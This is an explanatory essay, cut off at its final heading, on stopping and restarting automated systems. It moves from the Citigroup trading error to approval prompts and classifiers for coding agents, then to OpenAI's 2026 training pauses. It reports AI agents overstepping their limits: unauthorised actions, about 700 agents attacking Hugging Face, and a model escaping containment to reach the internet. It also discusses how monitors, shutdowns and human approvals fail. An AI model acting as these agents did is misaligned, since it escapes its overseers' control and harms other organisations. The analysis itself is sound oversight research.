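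The trader checked the value, but a data feed was down, and the field the trader looked at used a price of −1 instead of the real one. It showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the bank's financial soundness, counts 65 as hard blocks, which individual traders cannot override, like hard stops in hospital software, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. A second box then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

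The table follows the basket through the bank's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected others on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

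The program was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled everything at 9:10. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the start. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but they applied to each share order separately. A block cancelled an order only if it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, and $2 billion was 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader had intended. The smaller orders went ahead, although they came from the same typing mistake. Dozens of hard blocks in one basket were strong evidence that all of it was wrong, and the software could have held the whole basket until a second person had looked at it.

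Both regulators criticise the absence of a hard block on the basket's total value. Such a block would have cancelled every order. The bank's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London added one, set at $4 billion, within two weeks of the incident. That limit would catch a repeat of this mistake, but it would not stop a trader from entering a $58 million order as a $3 billion one.

They also fault the design of the pop-up. A clearer one might have helped, but the trader also accepted the second box, which was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times too large. The trader had already checked the value and believed it was right, so asking the same person to confirm it again added little protection.

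Habit may have made the warnings easier to dismiss. According to the PRA, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up in November 2020 that correctly warned of a problem. The trader said that such pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, the bank's auditors had found that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate, so the bank had little chance of noticing that people had stopped reading the warnings.

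Another safeguard suspended trading in a share when the price moved too far from its level at the start of the order, but it had been weak for two years. In March 2020, staff raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. At 15 percent, the control suspended only eight orders. Loosening a limit for a temporary reason without setting an end date has much the same effect as a bypass without a timer.

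The suspended orders were the part of this case most like a tripped machine, because they stayed stopped until a support desk released them. The desk was on leave that day for a British public holiday and had handed its duties to a team that normally monitored clients' orders. The covering team did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, its staff phoned trading desks and read news services to find the cause. They did not connect the fall to their own bank's suspended orders, and the trader noticed the error first.

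### Rules for stopping and for resuming

In trading, a kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Regulators say more about when a firm should stop than about when it may resume.

The American rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that prevent mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. The British rules that Citigroup broke similarly require trading limits, safeguards against mistaken orders, full testing and proper monitoring.

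None of the provisions that the regulators applied in these two cases sets conditions for reconnecting a system, such as identifying the cause or getting a second person's agreement. A firm can set such conditions for itself, and a careful one probably would. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator expects a plant's operators to understand why it tripped before they restart it.

In 2018, four years before the Citigroup incident, the bank's auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave it unable to monitor "kill switch activation and business resumption" effectively. Both regulators later ordered or accepted outside reviews, at Knight through the settlement and at Citigroup through the PRA, but these reviews covered the firms' controls in general and came weeks or months after the events.

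### What a timer can repair

A timed restart needs no approval, so nobody can approve it carelessly. Nobody loses money or status by keeping the market closed for the full 15 minutes, and nobody can reopen it early. However, the market reopens on schedule even if the danger has not passed.

Reopening a market before anyone has established the cause is reasonable in a panic. Much of the danger comes from a shortage of information and buyers, which can ease during a halt. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have worked this way, even though the large seller was still active. Keeping the market shut until the cause was known would also harm people who need to sell, and in March 2020 the cause was a pandemic, which no exchange could correct.

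Waiting does not repair a faulty program. If the exchanges had halted the affected shares for five minutes during the Knight incident, the router would still have been faulty when trading resumed. A timer alone would not fix a malfunctioning AI agent either.

If a bank released suspended orders automatically after a set time, catching a mistake before the release would depend a lot on luck. At Citigroup, the program began selling at 8:56:40, and the trader noticed something wrong at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. With a five-minute timer, any orders suspended before 9:02 would have resumed before anyone knew of the mistake. A 15-minute timer would have held all the suspended orders until the trader cancelled them, but the earliest could have been due for release little more than a minute later.

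## How people approve and resume AI agents

When an AI agent stops, its user often decides whether it may continue, whereas a halted stock market reopens according to set rules. Most evidence on these decisions concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. The most complete figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default on several plans. In this mode a *classifier*, a separate AI model, checks the riskier actions and blocks any that look dangerous, so users see far fewer prompts. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

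Anthropic explained the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares the classifier with people who approve actions by hand. The company was arguing for its own product, and nobody outside it has repeated the comparison.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. When Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single action, users rejected it 39 percent of the time.

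Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, because most of the commands are probably harmless. An automated reviewer can also have a high approval rate. In a sample of internal use, OpenAI found that the automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approved 99.1 percent of the requests it reviewed.

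Judging a plan also differs from judging a command, since users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another method. The 39 percent figure is some evidence that people read plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

Surveys give slightly more direct evidence of how carefully people decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. It found that 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because they were judging themselves.

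Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't seem to check its actions any more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

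Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also see more prompts.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

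To measure the decisions themselves, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

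The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, or neither stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
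| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one command in ten would have got past both the classifier and the testers. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of 116, or 5 percent. They would have added little protection, perhaps because the commands the classifier missed also looked the most ordinary.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles alert fatigue in hospitals, and habituation may be part of the cause.

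However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Either way, fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, since about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on.

The test setting could have biased the results in either direction. People often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. But the testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Developers working on a live customer database might refuse far more often.

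The comparison also doesn't show how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier post partly fills this gap with a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, in which the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions.

Anthropic also reported in that post that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It concluded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action by hand. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

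The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain. The classifier very likely does better than people clicking through approvals in a hurry, though it may not do better than a careful reviewer. Willison (2026) notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that outside researchers have since got past the classifier.

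### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database scored at least 7 out of 10.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm at that level that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

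The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most people who used it had chosen it, and they may have been doing safer work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, the most dangerous tasks end up in the manual group.

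Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that 6 of every 1,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, and that Anthropic's systems flagged all 6. If the systems flagged 95 of every 1,000 sessions in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 percent in manual mode and 2.4 percent in auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the size of this effect is unknown.

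### Turning the prompts off

Many users had already stopped answering some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules almost as broad, covering interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program.

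62 percent of users had either used a mode called "bypassPermissions" or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. The 97 percent approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had left on. The mode is a bypass in the industrial sense, though a user's own rules forbidding particular actions still apply, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page.

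Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Esso's Rotterdam refinery, by contrast, left its old bypass switches in place when it installed timers. Claude Code users can still restore their old rules by changing modes.

Automatic approval also appears in many accounts of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but did not make its effect clear. Like industrial accident reports, these cases cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

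People who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

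Anthropic suggests that experienced users approve less in advance and supervise more as the agent works. This interpretation is reasonable, but these users may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). These interruptions mostly steer the work, so they are weak evidence that users would stop a destructive command, which can finish before anyone reacts.

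### What happens after an automatic stop

Claude Code keeps running after a single block in auto mode. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* page describes a similar rule for Codex, which must find a safer path or stop and ask the user. These blocks are fairly common. Vorwerck reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one.

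If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. When it runs without a user interface, nobody can approve actions, so the process ends.

Users can also lift many of the blocks themselves. Anthropic's documentation describes a list of recently denied actions, where a user can press a key to mark one for retry. Users can also ask for the action in their next message, but they have to be specific. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

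A few blocks stay in place no matter what the user says, including the one against sending secrets to an outside service. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. These blocks are weaker than a hard stop that requires a pharmacist's agreement, because no second person is involved.

According to *Permission Modes*, an unofficial guide from Claude Code Playbook, auto mode stays off after a fallback until the user manually approves one action, which resets the count of blocks. The guide dates from when auto mode was still a research preview, so the details may have changed. If they haven't, users who approve the next action without reading it also let the agent return to working without them.

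OpenAI's system is closer to an industrial halt because it can pause the whole task in ChatGPT and Codex. It monitors agents that use the company's Astra models for signs that they have misinterpreted instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes.

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and what the agent did, and leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they believe the agent acted safely and as instructed, they can let the task continue where that option is available. This overrides the pause but doesn't turn off the monitor, which can pause the task again.

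Some chats end permanently. This can happen on a mobile phone, or when a customer's settings prevent OpenAI from retaining data, because the company then can't give a detailed explanation. Withholding the restart is sensible here, since a user who can't see the findings has little basis for deciding whether to resume.

OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own software, also does not allow a conversation to resume after a stop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically, to keep the records, and to have the person responsible review what the agent did. Someone could presumably still start the same task in a new conversation, so the protection depends partly on developers following these instructions.

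### What the agent has already done

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. OpenAI's monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so the agent may have deleted a file or sent out data before the monitor identifies the problem. An alert that reports a pause confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, so the developer still has to check whether the work stopped.

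Claude Code's classifier checks an action before it runs, so a blocked command has no effect. Blocking it doesn't undo the actions the classifier allowed earlier, including any mistakes. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deleting each original after copying it. If it is stopped halfway, the records are split between the two databases. Continuing might finish the job or lose the rest of the data, while starting again could fail because half the originals are gone.

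Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are impossible to undo. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its API were irreversible. If these were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks would include none and a few would include several.

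Users need a record of what the agent did to decide whether to resume it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The agent's own account may not be enough, as 62.6 percent of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

### Whether rarer questions get better answers

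Claude Code's fallback returns control to the user after the classifier has blocked several actions. In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 85 percent. If users did the same after a fallback, most of the dangerous commands the classifier had stopped could go ahead. Users may also have lost track of the task by then, since Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

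But the dangerous command the testers saw looked like another routine prompt. After a fallback, users have reason to suspect a problem, and they have answered far fewer questions beforehand. According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than in manual mode.

Asking people to approve fewer actions could leave them more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending the reviewer more actions can make an agent less safe, because routine requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones. This result comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers.

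In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected.

An experiment also suggests that a visible sign of trouble helps people notice an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks and still felt confident in their work. A halt is also a visible sign of trouble, but a less reliable one, because the agent may have done nothing wrong.

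The closest test of whether people scrutinize questions more when they get fewer of them had less encouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The table shows how often people approved those seven when the assistant asked.

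| How the assistant got permission | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 10 | 46.1% |
| It followed rules the user had set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

With the model's help, people saw fewer prompts, and seven of every ten concerned an unrequested action, compared with seven of 18 without it. Yet people who had the model's help approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the study found no benefit, but it does not show that the model made people less careful.

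In the group that set its own rules, people mostly chose to have the assistant ask for approval, then approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested. Yan could not determine why. No group's decisions had real consequences, and participants saw ten prompts in a few minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how someone who sees one prompt a week would respond.

Yan's participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing about 60 percent of unrequested actions when the assistant asked about every action. However, these actions were mostly milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants had no other task, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Clear wording and a lighter workload may therefore matter as much as the number of prompts.

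A person asked to approve an AI agent's command may not be able to tell from the command alone whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to remove old build files and recompile a program. The same command can be harmless in one workspace and dangerous in another.

Asking people fewer questions also helps less if most of those questions are false alarms. If one in every 1,000 agent actions is dangerous and the classifier has the error rates from Anthropic's earlier post, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Only about one block in six would be justified.

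Even three blocks in a row may share one harmless cause. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the user's company. Adding the server to the list of trusted destinations should prevent these blocks.

The case for agents asking users questions less often is therefore plausible but unproven. It is strongest where most of the remaining questions involve a real problem and the user can see what the action would do.

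### Approving an action and resuming a task

None of these studies tested a restart. Someone approving a prompt judges one action before it happens, while someone resuming a halted agent has to judge why it stopped, what it has already done and whether the rest of the task is safe. People might do this better than they approve prompts, because they have findings to read and the software sets no deadline. They might also do it worse, because hours of unfinished work are waiting and they have a much longer record to check. The testers' 13.6 percent refusal rate doesn't show which is more likely.

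OpenAI does not report in its guidance how often users continue after a pause, and there appears to be no published figure. Anthropic also does not report what users decide after Claude Code falls back to manual approval.

Like override rates in hospitals, a continuation rate would be hard to interpret alone. OpenAI warns that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, so the company would also have to check a sample of paused tasks and count how often users left a task stopped when there was a real problem.

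## How an AI developer stopped and restarted its training runs

OpenAI pauses its customers' agents and has also had to stop and restart its own work. It stopped parts of its research at least three times in 2026 after its models acted outside their limits. Most of what outsiders know about these stops comes from OpenAI, which has explained its rules in more detail than how staff applied them.

| Stop | Signal | What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before resuming |
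|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Unauthorised actions during internal use | Staff access to one model | New tests and safeguards, tried out on past failures |
| July and August | An attack on another company, then signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Some training, and work in which models could run code or reach the internet | Stronger security for each piece of work |
| 20 September | A model reaching the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A confirmed fix and more simulated attacks |

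In all three cases, OpenAI itself judged whether it had done enough to resume.

### Withdrawing one model and restoring it

The first stop involved a model OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had limited, monitored access to the model when it began taking unwanted actions the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

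OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, because it had tended to lose them. It added a monitor that tracks each task from start to finish, since a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session, but the employee using the model may continue it after deciding that the alarm was false. As in OpenAI's customer products, the person who can resume the work is someone who wants it finished.

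OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

A replay is a better test than restarting and waiting, because it begins with conditions that have already caused trouble. However, the model may behave differently the second time, leaving the monitor with nothing to catch. If engineers replay 20 failures and the model repeats only 10, the monitor could catch all 10 and its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 74 percent. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of actions caught.

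The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a destructive command that did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI rated it low severity, but a chemical plant would probably treat a similar event as a near miss and investigate it.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for disclosing the failures in detail. But he objected that better monitoring and memory reduce incidents without necessarily changing the model's tendency to break its restrictions to finish a task. If he is right, OpenAI had good reason to restart under supervision but much less reason to relax it later.

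### Clearing the work piece by piece

The second series of stops began on 19 July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity and halted its tests of models' hacking ability, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated using data from OpenAI and found that about 700 agents had taken part (METR, 2026).

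OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then examined each workload, or piece of computing work, to decide whether it could safely resume. Some workloads restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

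OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and study the model's behaviour.

Clearing each workload separately, like giving each valve in a plant its own reset, lets low-risk work resume without waiting for the most dangerous work and limits how much of the system a mistaken approval affects. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving workloads to the more secure environments. A significant number of other workloads were still waiting on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

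OpenAI also stopped training runs because of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

Unlike an ordinary trip, a warning about a model's ability means that a future failure could do more damage, even if nothing has gone wrong. If an escape by a stronger model would do ten times as much harm, the delay in the earlier comparison would be worthwhile even if an escape were a tenth as likely.

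OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing a model at the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI did not say in its August statement who had cleared the individual workloads.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

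In August, OpenAI also described a rule for stopping work in progress. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff pause a run if they are unsure whether it is safe. Suppose one in 20 of these alerts is real, and staff can clear 15 of the 19 false ones within half an hour. They pause the other five runs, including the dangerous one. This makes 20 percent of the pauses justified, compared with 5 percent if every alert led to a pause. If staff instead had to prove the danger before pausing, they would cause fewer delays but could let the dangerous run continue when the evidence was unclear.

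The example assumes that staff never clear a real alert by mistake. But the research team has a reason to want its run to continue, and a long series of false alerts could make everyone quicker to dismiss the next one. OpenAI's August statement does not include a false-alarm rate.

Half an hour is also a long time for a fast computer program. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. By comparison, Knight Capital's faulty trading software did its damage in 45 minutes.

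According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time. In OpenAI's own wording, it is up to the teams to pause the run. The difference matters if nobody acts, because only an automatic deadline would still stop the run.

The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI pays this even when nothing goes wrong, so if most alerts turn out to be false, the company may face more pressure to monitor less.

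### When the automatic shutdown failed

On 20 September, a research model gained internet access during a test in which it was supposed to have none. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

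The model may have kept running for about 2 hours and 48 minutes after the problem began. Almost 90 percent of that time came after a person had acknowledged the alert, so faster detection would have made little difference.

If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier. TechSpot does not report why they took so long. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, a clear signal that the model was still running would have helped. The reactor crew at Salem also did not realize at first that an automatic shutdown had failed.

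Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures on 18 August, 33 days earlier. He concludes that those measures were insufficient. They clearly failed to keep the model contained or to stop it promptly, but the monitor did detect the escape quickly. The September incident seems much smaller than the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents.

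### The restart on 1 October

OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models, as well as the run that had failed, according to TechSpot. Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's work on preparing for AI risks, described a broader pause, saying the company had stopped all use of those models until it had strengthened its systems.

OpenAI decided to resume only after it had confirmed that the security gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to look for weaknesses. The red-teaming was a search for causes other than the known gap, which made sense after two escapes through defences that the company had considered adequate.

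These conditions are stricter than a process plant's basic reset requirement but narrower than the nuclear industry's post-trip review, which also covers whether the safety equipment responded correctly. OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not respond correctly on 20 September, but the conditions that Kahn and TechSpot report do not specifically require a successful test of it. OpenAI may have tested it as part of the wider work.

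Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The model that had escaped did not resume training. OpenAI instead planned to start a new run with additional improvements to the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

Starting again is more expensive than continuing, but there is a good argument for it. Unlike a furnace, a model in training may learn that breaking a restriction helps it succeed, and closing the security gap would not remove that habit. A fresh run discards whatever the old model learned, but the same training methods could produce the habit again, so the value of restarting depends heavily on the alignment improvements.

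It is also unclear whether OpenAI had found every related incident before it restarted. According to Kahn, the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about the possible attempt when his article appeared.

Three weeks after the restart, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger containment and how the company used its best models to attack it. The models found several more weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. This suggests that the extra red-teaming was a serious test, and that only confirming the original fix would have been a poor basis for restarting.

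### Stopping within 35 seconds

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access. If a research model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

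A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which can come from a person or a rule. If someone had given that order on 20 September as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the model would have stopped less than 19 minutes after the problem began. Nearly all of that time would have been spent waiting for the alert and for someone to acknowledge it.

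According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, much as a furnace's gas valve closes when the power fails. An outage therefore causes spurious trips in many jobs at once. Frequent outages would give researchers a strong reason to want to bypass the system.

The overview also describes two later safety reviews. A model and its safeguards must pass one before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before public release. OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its own standards.

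Another change is the introduction of *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI had set out the idea on 28 September, during the pause, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities can appear unpredictably as models improve.

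A safety case could improve a restart decision by requiring staff to write down why they think the danger has passed. Other people could then check the evidence and look for causes the staff missed. But this works only if the reviewers can reject the argument and are independent enough to do so.

### Who judges the restart

By November, OpenAI had made its training runs much more likely to stop when something goes wrong. Staff have to clear a serious alert to keep a run going, some pauses are automatic, and the models also stop if the stopping system itself fails. None of these changes lets anyone outside the company decide whether to restart.

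OpenAI has a reason to restart sooner than would be best for everyone, because it bears the cost of the delay while much of the harm may fall on other organisations, as it did on Hugging Face. The company says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its pause had set it back in competition with other developers.

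There is some evidence that OpenAI does not always put speed first. It paused all its most capable models after one of them escaped, and it abandoned that model's training run. However, it made these decisions under intense public scrutiny, and the same staff might judge a restart differently after an incident that nobody outside the company had heard about.

OpenAI also bears more of the consequences of an accident than it did before July. California has sued the company over at least 80 escapes from its testing environments, according to EconoTimes, and wants a court to order safeguards. If the court agrees, OpenAI may have to meet conditions it did not set itself.

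METR investigated the July attack, and outside testers assess OpenAI's most capable models and their protections against misuse before public release. Neither task involves approving the restart of a training run. In August, OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but it did not promise them a veto. At Salem, by contrast, the nuclear regulator had to agree before the reactor could restart.

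An outside reviewer would need technical knowledge and access to confidential systems, and could take longer than the company's own staff. A reviewer who depended on OpenAI for future work might also be reluctant to refuse approval. These are good reasons to choose the reviewer carefully, but the company would still have a conflict of interest if its own staff did the review.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes other developers' promises to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before suitable protections are ready. This implies that work can resume once the protections are in place, but leaves open what a developer should check after a protection has failed and who should decide whether the repair is good enough.

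In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI has since proposed that developers adopt shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before moving past each limit. A company that needed to pause would then be at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors would have to meet the same standard. The proposal does not yet specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would show that its safeguards are adequate.

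## Designing the restart of an agent kill switch

OpenAI worked out the conditions for its 2026 restarts as the incidents happened. A company whose agents halt many times a day can't do that, so it has to decide in advance who may restart an agent and what evidence they need.

### A restart procedure in six states

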